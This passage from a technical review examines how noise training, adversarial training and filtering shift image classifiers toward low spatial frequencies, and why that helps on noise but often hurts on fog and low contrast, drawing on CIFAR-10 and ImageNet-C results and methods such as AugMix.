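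$$\log\frac{p(x\mid +1)}{p(x\mid -1)}=\sum_b\frac{(x_b+m_b)^2-(x_b-m_b)^2}{2v_b}=\sum_b\frac{2m_b}{v_b}\,x_b.$$

The most accurate classifier outputs $+1$ when this sum is positive, so its weight on each band is proportional to $m_b/v_b$. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses the general form of this rule, for any number of correlated inputs.

Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$ on every pixel adds $s^2$ to the variance of every band, provided that the bands are scaled to preserve energy. It leaves the class means alone. The best weights for noisy images are therefore

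$$w_b\propto\frac{m_b}{v_b+s^2}.$$

Training with noise barely changes the weight on a band whose variance is much larger than $s^2$, but it removes nearly all the weight from a band whose variance is much smaller.

As a hypothetical example, let the low band have $m=2$ and $v=4$, and the high band $m=0.2$ and $v=0.02$. The high band is much fainter but more reliable, since $m^2/v$, which measures the evidence a band supplies, is 2 in the high band and 1 in the low band. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no decision, so comparing two classifiers requires a common scale, chosen here so that the class margin, the average output for images with $y=+1$, equals 1.

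| | Trained without noise ($s^2=0$) | Trained with noise ($s^2=0.16$) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-band weight | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| High-band weight | 3.33 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 95.8% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy with white noise of variance 0.16 | 75.4% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy with a low-band disturbance of variance 9 | 90.5% | 75.2% |

Each weight measures the model's sensitivity to a band, as the change in output per unit of disturbance in that band. Noise training reduces sensitivity 3.6-fold in the high band and increases it 2.4-fold in the low band. The last two rows show the same pattern as CIFAR-10, where there is a gain of 11 points on noise and a loss of 15 on fog.

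With only two bands, some exchange is unavoidable. The fixed class margin requires

$$2w_L+0.2w_H=1,$$

so each reduction of 1 in the high-band weight forces an increase of 0.1 in the low-band weight. This fixes one weighted sum of the sensitivities, and it does not fix their total in any broader sense. The sum of the squared weights, which determines how strongly the output varies under white noise, falls from 11.1 to 1.05.

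A third informative band loosens the constraint. With a middle band that has $m=1$ and $v=1$, the constraint becomes $2w_L+w_M+0.2w_H=1$. Without noise, the best weights are 0.125 for the low band, 0.25 for the middle and 2.5 for the high. If the training images have an extra disturbance of variance 12 in the low band and 0.16 in the high band, the best weights become 0.08, 0.68 and 0.75. Sensitivity therefore falls in both the low and high bands and rises in the middle band.

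White noise does not produce that outcome. With $s^2=0.16$ in all three bands, the weights are 0.23, 0.42 and 0.54, so the low-band weight still rises, though by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.4. White noise always raises the weight of the band with the largest variance, which in photographs is the low band, because the same added variance reduces that band's $m/v$ by the smallest proportion. In the linear case, the loss on low-frequency corruptions therefore comes from the kind of noise used in training, and training with other disturbances could avoid it.

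Unlike a linear model, a deep network can respond to a fine pattern in one image and ignore the same pattern in another, and it can learn to separate noise from texture. The linear case shows only that an optimal learner would shift toward low frequencies under simple assumptions.

### Filters in front of the network

If reliance on low frequencies causes the losses on fog and contrast, then forcing a network to use them should cause similar losses without any noise in training. Yin and colleagues tested this by placing a fixed filter in front of the network and training it on the filtered images. Their accuracies, in percent, include:

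| Test images | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, low-pass | CIFAR-10, high-pass | ImageNet, no filter | ImageNet, low-pass | ImageNet, high-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 90.6 | 74.9 | 50.2 | 58.0 | 44.1 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 87.7 | 47.4 | 41.9 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
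| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 | 42.9 | 48.9 | 38.4 |

The low-pass filter reproduced the trade-off on both datasets. It reduced accuracy more on fog and contrast than on clean images, and increased accuracy on blur and noise. Accuracy rose most on glass blur, by 31 points on CIFAR-10, since blur removes fine detail and so has little effect on a network that never receives it.

On ImageNet, the high-pass filter produced the opposite trade-off. Accuracy rose by seven points on fog and five on contrast, but fell by four or five on each kind of noise and by only one on clean images. This is the best causal evidence for the frequency account, because reversing the intervention reversed the gains and losses. On CIFAR-10, the high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, but by only two points on fog, compared with 14 on shot noise.

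The high-pass filter is much milder than its name suggests. It keeps a square 31 waves wide out of 32 on CIFAR-10, and 223 out of 224 on ImageNet. It removes only the average brightness and the waves whose stripes run exactly horizontally or vertically. These make up less than 1% of the waves in an ImageNet picture. Much of the gain on foggy images could come from ignoring the average brightness, which fog can change.

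A shift toward low frequencies explains only part of what noise training does. On CIFAR-10, the low-pass filter raised accuracy on shot noise by seven points, while Gaussian augmentation raised it by 25. The filter removes nearly four-fifths of the noise energy, but the network has never learned to classify images with the noise that remains.

The low-pass network also lost only eight points in fog, compared with 18 for the noise-trained one, even though it could only use frequencies up to seven cycles across the image. This may be because noise training also shifts weight within the low band, from waves of several cycles toward the slowest ones. The linear formula predicts this shift, which would fit the Fourier heat maps, where the noise-trained model gets worse only at the very centre.

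Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, ran a similar test with a fixed blurring layer in front of the network. They also measured frequency preference directly with hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another from a different category. As they raised the cutoff frequency between the two, the network's classification switched from the category of the high-frequency photograph to that of the low-frequency one. A network that switches at a lower cutoff relies more on low frequencies.

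All the robust CIFAR-10 models that Li and colleagues tested switched at a lower frequency than the ordinary ones, including seven trained to resist adversarial examples and two trained to resist common corruptions. As they increased the strength of the blurring layer, average accuracy on corrupted images first rose and then fell. Most of the adversarially trained models lay close to the curve for these blurred networks, so their frequency preference alone predicts much of their average accuracy. The models trained for corruptions did better than the curve, so they must have gained something else. On ImageNet, the other models lay further from the curve.

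### High-frequency energy and the change in accuracy

Yin and colleagues also checked the explanation across all of CIFAR-10-C. For each of the 15 corruptions, they plotted the fraction of its energy at high frequencies against the change in accuracy relative to the naturally trained model, and they fitted a straight line for each of the other models. The lines slope upward for Gaussian augmentation, adversarial training and the low-pass filter. These models lose accuracy on corruptions with little high-frequency energy and gain it on those with a lot. For the high-pass filter, the losses grow as the high-frequency fraction rises.

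The linear classifier gives a reason to expect such a line. Suppose a random disturbance has total energy $E$, with a fraction $h$ of it in the high band. It adds

$$E\left[(1-h)\,w_L^2+h\,w_H^2\right]$$

to the variance of the classifier's output. This changes in a straight line as $h$ changes, and so does the difference between two classifiers. It also depends on $E$, so two corruptions with the same share of high-frequency energy can have different effects if one is stronger. The fraction on the horizontal axis leaves that out.

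The upward slopes are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the naturally trained model has much more room to improve on noise than on fog, and Gaussian augmentation trains on something close to the test noise. The 15 points also include three similar kinds of noise and five kinds of blur, so they amount to fewer than 15 independent tests. Room for improvement cannot explain the high-pass result, though, because that network lost the most accuracy on noise, where the baseline was already weak.

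### Adversarial training and the spectrum of attacks

Adversarial training adds no random noise, but in the linear case it changes the weights in nearly the same way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* analyses a learner that fits a normal distribution to each of two categories while an adversary moves every example by a limited distance. For small limits, the learner still finds the true class means, but it overestimates the variances. In the separate-band version used above, the learned variance is

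$$v'=\frac{v}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{v}{\lambda}+\frac{v^2}{4}},$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the distance the adversary may move an example. The increase, $v'-v$, always lies between $1/\lambda$ and $2/\lambda$, whatever the band. The adversary therefore has almost the same effect as white noise. With $1/\lambda=0.1$, the weights in the two-band example become 0.39 and 1.06, close to the 0.41 and 0.94 from Gaussian noise.

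Attacks on the trained model show this shift. Against a linear classifier, the most harmful change of a given norm is proportional to the weights, so the attack's spectrum shows how sensitive the classifier is to each frequency. In the example, the low-band part of the attack grows from one-twentieth of the high-band part to more than a third.

Yin and colleagues attacked the naturally and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on every test image and averaged the spectra of the changes that caused an error. For the naturally trained model, the changes had roughly equal strength at all frequencies. For the adversarially trained model, they were concentrated at low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of photographs. Yin and colleagues caution that such spectra depend on how the attacker searches, so the results describe one method of attack and not every possible adversarial example.

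*What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) reports the same low-frequency concentration for a smaller CIFAR-10 network, and finds that an adversarially trained network has smoother filters than a naturally trained one. The shift is only partial. In *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023), adversarial training greatly reduced a network's vulnerability to high-frequency noise, but noise still did more harm as its high-frequency share increased. The two-band example also keeps a larger weight on the high band after training.

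A result from Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues is harder to fit to the linear account. They measured the smallest change within each frequency band that makes a network switch categories. Adversarial training increased the size of this change in every band, and most of all at high frequencies. The network became insensitive to high frequencies even though the perturbations produced during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had hardly any high-frequency content at any stage.

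They attribute this to how abruptly a deep network can change which features it uses. They created an artificial dataset with two features, either of which could separate the categories, and varied the size of the first while keeping the second at 20. The network relied on the second feature when the first was smaller than 0.2, but switched almost entirely to the first once it exceeded 0.5. Small low-frequency changes to the training images could similarly lead a network to drop its high-frequency features. On this explanation, the shift results from both how deep networks learn and how much noise each frequency band receives.

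### Differences between datasets and architectures

The shift from high to low frequencies is clearest on CIFAR-10. Maiya and colleagues attacked networks one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the naturally trained network, and low-frequency attacks worked best against the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, naturally trained networks were already most vulnerable at low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training reduced vulnerability across the spectrum without reversing the pattern. The spectra were similar when the researchers shrank the images or changed the network design, so the dataset seems to be responsible for the difference.

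This doesn't conflict with the trade-off Yin measured on ImageNet, because "high frequency" means something different there. An ImageNet picture 224 pixels wide can hold waves of up to 112 cycles, while a CIFAR-10 picture can hold only 16. A wave of 20 cycles is finer than anything in a CIFAR-10 picture but counts as fairly low frequency on ImageNet. Noise training can therefore shift an ImageNet network from waves of 20 cycles toward waves of two without affecting the highest frequencies.

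Newer architectures also differ from the networks in the early studies. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, compared convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local filters, with vision transformers, which divide it into patches and relate every patch to every other. They passed adversarial examples through a low-pass filter and gradually let in higher frequencies. With only low frequencies, ordinary convolutional networks did about as well on adversarial images as on clean ones. Their accuracy on adversarial images rose to around 40% as the filter let in more frequencies, then fell to zero once it included the middle and high ones. Transformers began to fail at lower frequencies, and on CIFAR-10 their accuracy at low frequencies was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower on adversarial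 images than on clean ones.

Chen and colleagues also swapped frequency bands between clean and adversarial images to see which bands made the attack effective. The middle and high frequencies did so against an ordinary convolutional network. For an adversarially trained network, it was the low and middle frequencies, as one would expect from Yin's spectra.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) supports the contrast between datasets. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced a network's dependence on high frequencies. On ImageNet, an ordinary vision transformer already depended less on high frequencies and depended strongly on middle ones.

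Results are less consistent for models trained on both images and text. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports that attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, depend on middle and high frequencies, and that attacks restricted to low frequencies are inefficient. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that low-frequency and high-frequency attacks were both highly effective against models that answer questions about images.

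If a network already relies little on high frequencies, noise training should shift it less, and it should lose less accuracy on foggy images. Chen and colleagues' comparison of transformers with convolutional networks does not test this prediction, because they measured accuracy on adversarial and filtered images, not on foggy or low-contrast ones.

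## Where spatial frequency fails to predict the result

If noise training hurts accuracy in fog because the noise mainly hides high frequencies, then training with noise that hides low frequencies should help. The linear classifier leads to the same prediction, since disturbing the low band of the training images reduces the weight on that band. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, but accuracy in fog fell.

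### Training on noise with the spectrum of fog

They measured how strongly the benchmark's fog changes each wave in a typical image, then built a random disturbance with the same strengths:

$$\sum_{i,j} z_{i,j}\,U_{i,j},\qquad z_{i,j}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2).$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is the single-frequency pattern used in the Fourier heat maps, and $\sigma_{i,j}$ matches the typical size of fog's change along that pattern. Yin and colleagues call the result "fog noise". Its average spectrum is the same as that of fog. They added it to the training images and tested the network on real benchmark fog, with these accuracies in percent:

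| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Training with fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

Training with noise that matches the spectrum of fog lowers average accuracy across the five fog severities from 90.0% to 75.5%. Training with white Gaussian noise gives 71.9%, so matching the spectrum recovers less than four of the 18 points lost with white noise. Lower general accuracy can explain only a small part of the drop, because the drop grows from five points in the mildest fog to 28 in the thickest.

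The network's Fourier heat map shows that it is more robust than the naturally trained model to low-frequency waves added one at a time. Yet the same training made it less robust to fog, which consists mostly of such waves, so a good heat map does not guarantee good accuracy on a real corruption.

### What a matched spectrum leaves out

Fog noise has the right average strength at each frequency, but it has no connection to the picture underneath. Real fog does. A simple model of fog blends each pixel with a pale veil $F$, so that a fraction $t$ of the original picture remains:

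$$C(X)=tX+(1-t)F,\qquad C(X)-X=(1-t)(F-X).$$

The change that fog makes to a picture includes a faded negative of that picture, as does the change made by the contrast corruption. So fog always weakens the picture, while independent noise is as likely to strengthen a given spatial-frequency component as to weaken it.

Suppose $t=1/2$ and the veil and the picture are equally strong at some low frequency. In the foggy image, each appears at half strength, so their energies are equal. Noise with the same spectrum leaves the picture at full strength and adds a disturbance with half the picture's energy, so the training task with noise is easier than the test with fog.

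Fog weakens an image's fine detail but adds almost none of its own, because its veil is smooth. Matched noise leaves the fine detail at full strength but adds random detail with a quarter as much energy. Training on this noise may therefore make a network rely less on fine detail that it could still use in real fog. This would help explain why the training did harm rather than merely failing to help.

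The gap in the frequency account is even clearer for lowered contrast. The two-category linear classifier would make no extra errors on low-contrast images, because halving every input halves the output and leaves its sign unchanged. Its errors come from added variance, which lowering contrast does not produce. Real networks make more errors at low contrast, so something other than the balance of weights between frequency bands must contribute.

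A spectrum also omits phase, the position of each wave. The waves in a cloud of fog line up to form patches with soft boundaries, while those in fog noise have independent random positions. Phase also matters in the picture itself. *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness* (2023) describes networks trained on images with their original phases but altered amplitudes, or wave strengths. One of these networks was about as robust to common corruptions as a network trained on clean images, scoring 0.7 points higher.

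*Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (2021) reports that convolutional networks learn from both amplitude and phase but rely more on amplitude unless training discourages it. Two corruptions with the same spectrum can therefore disrupt different information, and a network may be robust to only one of them.

### Are low frequencies harder to ignore?

Yin and colleagues offer another explanation. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones. As evidence, they point out that accuracy drops much faster when they filter out low frequencies than high ones.

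On this hypothesis, a network trained on high-frequency noise can easily reduce its errors by no longer using the noisy frequencies. A network trained on low-frequency noise has to keep using the noisy frequencies and learn to separate the picture from the noise, so what it learns about random shading might not carry over to fog.

The hypothesis is plausible, but Yin and colleagues did not test it directly, and the other evidence is mixed. Maiya and colleagues' deletion experiments support the hypothesis for ImageNet. However, when Yin and colleagues used a high-pass filter to remove the average brightness from ImageNet images, accuracy fell only slightly on clean images and rose on foggy ones, so models can evidently do without some low-frequency content.

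*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* gives a stronger reason for doubt. In the main experiments, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on tasks such as identifying fabrics, kinds of ground, and tissue types under a microscope. They split each image into frequency components, removed the lowest ones from both training and test images, and trained a new network for each number of components removed.

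Removing low frequencies raised accuracy on clean images by up to 10%. On the ground-terrain task, removing only the lowest component raised average accuracy over six training configurations from 69.0% to 76.0%, and removing four raised it to 76.8%. The lowest component is the average brightness of each colour channel, so most of the gain came from hiding that cue.

These networks relied heavily on low frequencies even though they classified better without them. The paper's explanation is that learning a few simple cues reduces the loss quickly, which leaves little pressure to learn many fine ones. Networks may therefore rely on low frequencies because they learn them first, whether or not the task requires them.

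The results in fog partly support the frequency account. The texture networks did badly even in the mildest fog, and they did better once the researchers removed the low frequencies the networks depended on. But they were still much less accurate in fog than on clean images. The benchmark's fog also changes high frequencies, which the retrained networks had come to rely on, although the change is faint and shows up only on a logarithmic scale.

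As the researchers removed more low-frequency components, accuracy on blurred images rose in some cases and fell in others, although a shift toward high frequencies should make a network worse on them. The researchers attribute this to two opposing effects. The network learns better features for the task, but blur damages more of the features it now uses. The corruption's frequencies alone aren't enough to predict which effect will be larger.

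The CIFAR-10 networks, which rely on a wider range of frequencies, lost little accuracy in the mildest fog and more at the next two severities. How much accuracy a network loses in fog therefore depends on which cues it has learned.

### Other ways to change a network's frequency preference

The frequency account does better when researchers change the network's sensitivity directly. A network's Jacobian records how much a small change in each pixel changes each output. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) reports experiments on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, in which training pushed the Jacobian toward low frequencies. As the account predicts, the networks became more robust to adversarial examples and high-frequency corruptions, but less robust to low-frequency corruptions.

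Changing the training images gives less predictable results. Zhang and colleagues found that FastDINOv2, which trains on shrunken images early on, made small gains on fog and contrast but did worse on noise. They conclude that the network relies more on high frequencies, although the early training might be expected to produce a preference for low ones. They attribute this to the network seeing fine detail late in training.

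The other corruptions show only a loose pattern. Accuracy rose from 43.8% to 45.5% on frost and barely changed on brightness, but fell by one to three points on all four types of noise. It rose by two points on motion blur but fell by two on Gaussian and defocus blur. Zhang and colleagues class blur as a mid-frequency corruption, whereas Yin and Saikia place it toward the high end. With 5,000 test photographs and no reported spread between training runs, differences of one point are hard to tell from chance.

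The choice of baseline matters more. The baseline in the comparison above was trained for 250 epochs, or training rounds, and the network that started on shrunken images for 200. Their accuracy on clean images is nearly equal, so this is the better comparison for detecting a frequency preference. Zhang and colleagues also report a standard network trained for 200 epochs, and the network that started on shrunken images beats it on every corruption, including Gaussian noise (29.6% against 21.7%). Whether the method shows a trade-off therefore depends on whether the networks are matched on clean accuracy or on training time.

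Adding noise to one patch of each image was supposed to push the network back toward low frequencies. It greatly improved accuracy on noise, as the frequency account predicts, but it also slightly improved accuracy on all four corruptions that Zhang and colleagues class as low-frequency (brightness, frost, fog and contrast).

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two methods. Compared with the 250-epoch baseline, the combined network gained 21 to 28 points on noise and up to five on low-frequency corruptions. It lost almost three points on pixelation, and its Fourier heat map shows more errors in the middle-to-high range. The remaining weaknesses were not at low frequencies.

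### Weight decay, lost resolution and noise

A preference for low frequencies does not always protect against noise either. Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, studied L2 regularisation, also called weight decay, which penalises a network for having large weights. Lu trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without it and tracked the high-frequency energy in the filters of the first layer. With $E_0$ as that energy at the start of training and $E_1$ at the end, Lu's measure is

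$$\mathrm{SSR}=\frac{E_0-E_1}{E_0}.$$

High-frequency energy grew to 5.5 times its initial value in the network without regularisation and to 2.4 times in the regularised one (fractional reductions of $-4.46$ and $-1.40$), so the increase was 3.2 times as large without regularisation. The regularised network was more accurate on clean images (94.5% against 92.0%) and beat the other by more than 6% on low-resolution images, but it lost accuracy faster as Lu added Gaussian noise.

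Gaussian augmentation also shifts networks toward low frequencies, yet it greatly improves their accuracy on noise. Lu suggests that the regularised network has specialised in clean, smooth signals and lacks redundant features. Ignoring high frequencies, like applying Yin's low-pass filter, removes only part of white noise, and a network that has never trained on noisy images may handle the remaining noise poorly.

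Lu's evidence for a low-frequency preference has a weakness, though. The measure includes only high-frequency energy, and L2 regularisation shrinks weights at all frequencies. A filter whose weights all shrank by the same factor would therefore score as though it had suppressed high frequencies. ResNets rescale the output of each layer, so such a change would have little effect on what the network computes. Dividing the high-frequency energy by the low-frequency energy would have avoided the problem.

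Lu also trained a small network to fit a sum of three sine waves. Moderate regularisation reduced the variance the network explained by 3% for the slowest wave, 43% for the middle one and 34% for the fastest. This shows some selectivity, but the waves differed in how quickly the function's output varies with its input, not in how quickly brightness varies across an image. A network whose output changes smoothly with its input can still depend on fine detail in the image.

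The study covers one network design on one small dataset, but its results on low-resolution and noisy images are a reason not to treat "high-frequency corruptions" as one group. Blur and lost resolution remove detail, while noise adds a disturbance, and a network can get better at handling missing detail while getting worse at handling noise.

### Edges as well as frequencies

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, describe a network that reverses the usual pattern. They used distillation to train a 34-layer ResNet on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with both the correct labels and a teacher network's output probabilities as targets. The teacher had been trained on recordings of ImageNet pictures from an event camera, which records only changes in brightness and so picks out the edges of moving objects.

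Noise confined to a narrow band near the highest spatial frequencies the images can hold reduced the student's accuracy by 12.2 points, compared with 29.6 for an ordinary ResNet-34. The gap was smaller for noise at low and middle frequencies. Given these results, one would expect the student to do better than the ordinary network on the benchmark's noise corruptions and worse on fog.

Contrary to what spatial frequency would predict, the student was consistently more accurate than the ordinary network in fog, even though it was less accurate on clean images (69.7% against 73.9%). On the four types of noise, it did about as well as the ordinary network or worse.

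Kihara and colleagues attribute this to the student's reliance on edges. They split an edge map of a photograph into frequency bands and found most of its energy in the low and middle bands, with almost none at the finest frequencies. White noise disturbs the bands that carry the edges, so tolerating very fine noise gives the student little protection against it. Fog and JPEG compression leave the main outlines largely in place, and the student does well on both.

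This account also fits some corruptions where the result changes with severity. The student beats the ordinary network under mild pixelation and elastic distortion but falls behind when these become severe enough to break up the outlines. Its advantage on blurred images is small and can disappear at high severity, since blur also softens edges. Lowered contrast follows the same pattern but fits the account less well, because it fades edges without breaking them.

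Reliance on edges cannot be the whole explanation, because edge-based recognition and tolerance of fine noise can occur separately. Kihara and colleagues trained another student with a teacher that had learned from edge maps of ordinary photographs. This student got better at recognising sketches, but it lost 35.5 points to the finest noise, more than the ordinary network did. A third student learned from a teacher trained on differences between slightly shifted copies of each photograph. It lost only 10.7 points to the finest noise, yet it was worse than the ordinary network at recognising sketches.

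The spectrum of the teacher's images would also have been a poor predictor of the student's sensitivity to noise. Power falls with frequency as $1/f^{1.48}$ in the event-camera images and $1/f^{2.46}$ in the ImageNet photographs, so the teacher learned from images with relatively more high-frequency content. The student nevertheless became less sensitive to high-frequency noise.

The size of that effect depends on how the networks are tested and trained. Replacing the square frequency band with a circular one and halving the noise strength made the measured losses about a hundred times smaller. When Kihara and colleagues retrained both networks for longer and with stronger augmentation, the student lost 21.1 points under the finest noise and the ordinary network lost 25.3, a much smaller difference than before.

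### Frequency bias across 48 ImageNet models

The studies above all compare a few networks. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compares 48 versions of ResNet-50 with the same architecture but different training. It tests each model on photographs that keep only the lowest frequencies, with cutoffs at 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the highest frequency. Low-frequency bias is the model's average accuracy on these photographs divided by its accuracy on unfiltered ones. High-frequency bias is the same ratio for photographs with those low frequencies removed.

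They then ranked the models by each bias and by their results on several kinds of test, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. Over all 48 models, low-frequency bias had no meaningful correlation with most kinds of generalisation, the exception being robustness to adversarial attacks. A few of their models show why, with accuracies in percent:

| Training | Low-frequency bias | High-frequency bias | Clean images | ImageNet-C |
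|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.63 | 0.01 | 76.2 | 41.1 |
| Newer standard recipe | 0.66 | 0.01 | 80.3 | 50.0 |
| Noise training | 0.79 | 0.01 | 67.2 | 44.4 |
| Adversarial training, pixel limit of 8 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 54.5 | 28.8 |
| Mixed image transformations | 0.84 | 0.09 | 75.8 | 59.5 |

The adversarially trained model and the noise-trained one have almost the same low-frequency bias, but their accuracies on corrupted images differ by more than 15 points. The newer standard recipe raises accuracy on corrupted images by nine points over the original while barely changing either bias.

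The relation also depends on the kind of training, and pooling adversarially trained models with the others hides the trend in each group. Among adversarially trained models, those with more low-frequency bias were less accurate on both clean and corrupted images. Among the others, models with more of this bias did moderately better on everything except clean photographs and ones similar to them.

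High-frequency bias correlated with better results on everything except adversarial attacks, the reverse of what many researchers had assumed. Gavrikov and Keuper warn against drawing strong conclusions from this correlation, because even the models with the strongest high-frequency bias classified only about a tenth of the high-pass photographs correctly, and the benefit levelled off after a small initial rise. Gavrikov and Keuper also measured which frequency of added noise harms each model most, but it did not correlate with any of their benchmarks.

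These weak correlations are consistent with a trade-off between corruption types. ImageNet-C averages over noise, blur, fog and contrast, so if low-frequency bias helps with noise and hurts in fog, the two effects could cancel. Correlating the bias with robustness to each corruption separately would have been a better test. However, the results count against the broader idea that moving a network toward low frequencies makes it more robust overall.

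A model can classify well from both low and high frequencies. The model trained on mixed image transformations has the highest low-frequency bias of all 48 and one of the highest high-frequency biases. Noise training, however, often improves classification from one band while worsening it from the other.

### Which predictions hold

Yin and colleagues conclude that the link between frequency and robustness is strongest for high-frequency corruptions, and later evidence supports this. Training with moderate noise usually improves accuracy on noise, and shifting a network's sensitivity toward low frequencies helps against corruptions confined to high frequencies. But Lu's and Kihara's results show that a network that has become less sensitive to fine detail in some other way may be no more accurate on white noise, because white noise also contains low frequencies.

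For low-frequency corruptions, it is hard to predict even whether accuracy will rise or fall. Accuracy in fog fell both with Gaussian augmentation and with noise that matched fog's spectrum, but it rose slightly when Zhang and colleagues confined the noise to a patch. It also rose in a network trained to rely on edges. Predicting accuracy in fog requires accounting for the corruption's spatial structure, its effect on contrast and the cues the network has learned from its dataset, and testing the network on fog is the most reliable way to find out.

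## Training methods that improve both ends of the spectrum

Training on a varied mixture of image transformations can improve accuracy on noise, fog and lowered contrast at the same time. Yin and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10 with AutoAugment, a set of transformations selected by an automated search for accuracy on clean images. They removed its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark tests both. With natural training set at 100, the mean corruption error (mCE) was then 64 for AutoAugment, compared with 98 for Gaussian augmentation and 108 for adversarial training.

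### AutoAugment and held-out corruptions

Yin and colleagues also ran an "all-but-one" experiment, in which they trained on every corruption except the one they were testing. Selected accuracies from both experiments, in percent, were:

| Corruption | Natural | AutoAugment | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 96.3 | 96.9 | 95.5 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 78.3 | 93.4 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 85.6 | 90.2 |
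| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 88.4 | 94.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 96.4 | 94.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 95.3 | 90.2 |

AutoAugment lost accuracy on only one of the 15 corruptions, pixelation. It gained less on noise than Gaussian augmentation, which reached 92% on shot noise.

On ImageNet, AutoAugment raised accuracy from 44.9% to 58.0% on Gaussian noise, from 57.2% to 65.3% on fog and from 44.5% to 56.6% on contrast. Pixelation improved by ten points this time, and accuracy fell only on zoom blur, from 36.6% to 34.0%. The losses on the two datasets are small and affect different corruptions, so the gains don't seem to cause them.

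If AutoAugment causes a larger loss of robustness, it must be to perturbations outside the benchmark. Yin and colleagues found single frequencies at which the AutoAugment model was less robust than the naturally trained one, and they advise researchers to look for new blind spots of this kind. The losses are probably not at the lowest frequencies, at least on ImageNet, where AutoAugment's Fourier heat map has a larger region of low error around the centre than the maps for natural training and Gaussian augmentation.

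The all-but-one experiment covered 13 corruptions, because software problems kept motion blur and snow out of the training data. Accuracy rose on 12 of the 13 and fell slightly on brightness. Some of these gains are less impressive than they look because the training images included similar corruptions. When shot noise was the test, for example, they still included speckle and impulse noise. Fewer corruptions in the benchmark resemble fog, and accuracy on it rose by only 0.6 points. The result for each corruption also comes from a different set of networks, so the experiment does not produce a single network that performs well on all of them.

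### AugMix

*AugMix* (2019) introduces a method of the same name for making training images more varied while keeping them realistic. Variety helps because networks tend to memorise a fixed set of alterations, but applying many operations in sequence can quickly degrade a photograph until it no longer resembles a natural image.

AugMix therefore uses several separate sequences of operations and blends the results. For an image $x$, it draws $k$ random sequences $A_1,\dots,A_k$ of operations such as rotation, shearing and posterisation, which reduces the number of brightness levels. It averages their outputs with random weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, and then blends that average with the original:

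$$x'=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,A_i(x),$$

where $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

The second part of the method penalises the network for changing its answer. AugMix makes two altered versions of each image, and the network assigns probabilities to the categories for the original and both versions. Call these three sets of probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and their average $\bar p$. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

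$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\sum_{c}p_j(c)\log\frac{p_j(c)}{\bar p(c)},$$

where $c$ runs over the categories. It is zero only when all three predictions are identical. Training adds a multiple of this penalty to the ordinary classification loss, so a correct answer on the original image is no longer enough.

Rusak and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix was more accurate than the naturally trained network on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. Accuracy rose from 29% to 41% on Gaussian noise and from 39% to 51% on contrast, but only from 46% to 47% on fog. Accuracy on clean images rose about as much as on fog, from 76.1% to 77.5%, so AugMix avoids the usual loss on fog without making the network especially robust to it.

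### Noise combined with stylised images

Rusak and colleagues got a much larger improvement in fog by combining noise with stylised images, which keep the shapes in a photograph but replace its textures with those of a painting. On ImageNet-C, their networks had the following accuracies in percent:

| Training | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 29 | 46 | 39 |
| Noise | 58 | 44 | 39 |
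| Stylised images | 41 | 47 | 43 |
| Noise and stylised images | 57 | 57 | 53 |

Training with noise or stylisation alone does little for fog, but combining them adds 11 points and keeps nearly all of the gain on noise. This is possibly because noise hides fine texture and stylisation makes texture misleading at every scale, which leaves shape as the most reliable cue. Kihara and colleagues' edge-based network also did well in fog.

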